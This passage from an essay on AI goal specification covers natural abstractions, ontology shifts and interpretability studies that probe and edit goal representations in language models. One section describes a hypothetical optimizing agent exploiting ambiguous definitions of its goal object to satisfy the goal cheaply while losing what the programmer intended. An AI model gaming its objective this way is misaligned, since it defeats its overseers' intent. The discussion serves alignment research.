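*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises a similar problem about a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese. The mouse's goal could be to get this piece, to get any piece, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it now and eat it later. In general, it's hard to distinguish a goal described by n statements from one described by the same statements plus one more. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively.

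That conclusion goes further than the example supports. An experimenter could swap the cheese for another piece and see whether the mouse still goes for it, or destroy the γ⁻ and see whether the agent is satisfied with a copy. Each test rules out some interpretations, but there are always more cases that nobody has tested.

### The case that detection does most of the work

A goal could in principle refer to any region of a spacetime field. In a field of 1,000 cells over 1,000 steps, specifying an arbitrary region takes a million bits, one for each point. If a detector finds 20 particles in the field, specifying one of them takes fewer than five bits. By this count, detection and tracking supply nearly all the information needed to identify the goal's object, and a brief hint from the programmer supplies the rest.

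Children seem to learn words in this way. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth considers how a baby learns the word "apple". There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit images, and each could count as an apple or not. A learner with no expectations would need a label for every image, but babies need only one or two. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a child must do nearly all the work of finding possible referents before hearing the word.

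Wentworth explains this with the natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which many kinds of mind will converge on similar concepts, mostly the ones people already use. Wentworth extends the account of the flower to argue that noise leaves distant observers with the same few facts about an object, whatever kind of mind they have. Even an alien could notice that the pattern people call "tree" occurs in many places and that examining one tree helps predict others. As evidence, Wentworth and Lorell point out that human language works at all, that neural networks appear to contain concepts people can recognize, and that researchers can graft parts of one network onto another.

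If the hypothesis is right, ontology shifts may also be less dangerous than the diamond story suggests. A reader of the Arbital article objects that an agent must have some mechanism for learning what "programmer" means, and can use it again when it adopts a new physics. Or, more probably, its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust along with its beliefs about physics. On this view, the crisis arises only because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition into the agent by hand.

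This is a good objection to hand-written definitions, but it depends on the original mechanism having attached the word to the right thing. An agent that learned "diamond" from pictures could have learned to value whatever produces such pictures, and it would carry that mistake into the new physics just as easily.

Arbital suggests a related approach. Programmers could restrict the agent to explanations written in a language they can read, then search each new model for things that fit a description of carbon, such as objects that bond to four similar objects in a tetrahedron. If several things fit, the agent would ask the programmers. But "the programmers" is also a concept in the agent's model, so an ontology shift could leave the agent unsure whom to ask.

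### The case that it does not

The count of 20 particles holds only if everyone uses the same list. In the coarser model, whether the β is on the list at every step depends on where the blocks begin. The labels that Rupe and colleagues found for weather systems didn't carry over when they changed the grid. The agreement between neural networks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most were trained on photographs and text that people chose to record, at a human scale. A network trained on other data might find other objects.

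The translation guarantee for natural latents has a similar limit, because it covers only models that make the same predictions. According to the discussion under Wentworth and Lorell's forum post, the theorem isn't known to tolerate small disagreements, although there are partial ways around this. This is a problem for ontology shifts, since an agent usually adopts a new physics because it predicts something different. Another point raised in the discussion is that people often care about things that ordinary sensors can't determine.

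Many values don't concern a localized object. Someone may want a fair trial, or want no genocide to happen anywhere, even where no camera would record it. An agent could also aim to keep the parity of a Rule 150 ring even, and parity has no location to trace. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that concepts such as cars, rolling and orangeness will need structures built from several latents, and describes that work as unfinished. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that the theory's examples cover too few kinds of concept and that the mathematics is only loosely tied to them.

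The most serious objection is that an optimizing agent may create situations in which the different definitions of an object disagree. In ordinary histories they all give the same answer, so the differences go unnoticed, but a capable agent looks for the easiest way to satisfy its goal. With the traced-region goal, it could steer a γ⁺ into the γ⁻ to produce a β, which stands still and is easier to guard. If the γ⁻ is alone on an infinite row, the agent hardly has to do anything, because the backgrounds on its two sides are in opposite phases and no change to a finite number of cells can remove the mismatch. Even if the particle were scrambled beyond recognition, some departure from the background would always remain.

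This is why the bit count is misleading. Fewer than five bits may be enough to pick out the right particle today, but they don't settle whether the β counts, or whether a copy does. Each of those questions may need only one more bit, but an agent that guesses even one wrongly can satisfy the goal while losing what the programmer cared about. Detection removes most of the search, but the agent still needs to ask the programmer these questions. It does make them easier to ask, because a programmer can answer a question about a β but not one about a million cells.

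### Looking for goals inside trained models

If selection depends on information about the agent, one could try to read that information from the agent's internal workings. Researchers usually train a probe, a simple function that predicts some fact from a network's activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) recommends keeping the probe simple, so that it doesn't compute the fact itself, and checking by intervention that the network uses the information. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did both with an agent trained on a box-pushing puzzle. Probes revealed which way the agent planned to push boxes, and adding the probes' vectors to the agent's activations changed the plan.

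Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through a grid of up to 15 by 15 squares towards a goal square. A probe roughly located both the model and the goal. On the largest grids, the probe's estimates were on average less than two squares from the true positions. Of the model's moves that were wrong for the true positions, 58 per cent were right for the estimated ones, so many apparent lapses in pursuing the goal were mistakes about where things were.

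Reading the goal's location was much easier than changing it. The team replaced activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was elsewhere. This changed the model's choice of action only if they replaced every layer at once, and only at certain tokens. Replacing one layer at the tokens where the probe worked had no effect. The probe had found information about the goal's location, but not where the model used it.

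In some grids the researchers left a key that opened nothing and was not part of the model's assigned goal. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress, since collecting them usually helps in games. Someone inferring the goal from behaviour alone might have concluded that it included the key.

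Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, obtained stronger causal evidence. They gave a 64-layer coding model lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes, and found an internal signal of the next task in the outputs of 122 attention heads. Another run of the model could turn the signal from several tokens before the code began into a correct description in plain English more than 90 per cent of the time. When they moved the signal from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually carried out the same task in C++, so the signal represents what to do rather than which characters to write.

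The signal also lasts while the model writes the code, for longer than passing it from token to token could explain. Each pass to a later token uses up a layer, and the signal becomes readable only after about layer 40, so a chain of tokens could pass it on at most 24 times. Yet it lasts well beyond 30 tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task list, compares it with the code written so far, and works out again what remains to be done, rather than carrying the goal forward. To test this, they altered what a larger set of 250 heads read from the task list, while the rest of the model read the original. The model switched to the substituted task about 94 per cent of the time. Transferring the heads' record of progress worked 57 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the same edit to randomly chosen heads.

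So the goal inside the network is also a pattern that lasts while its substrate changes, because the model rebuilds it at new positions as the text grows. In this experiment, the choice of task came from the prompt, where a person had specified it. The heads gave access to that choice, and editing their input changed it.

Neither study tested whether a goal follows an object. The coding tasks are kinds of operation and involve no individual object to track. In the grids, the goal square stayed in one place throughout each run, so the model's behaviour fits a goal of reaching that location as well as a goal of reaching the square itself. An experimenter could distinguish the two by moving the goal square halfway through a run and leaving an identical one in its old place.
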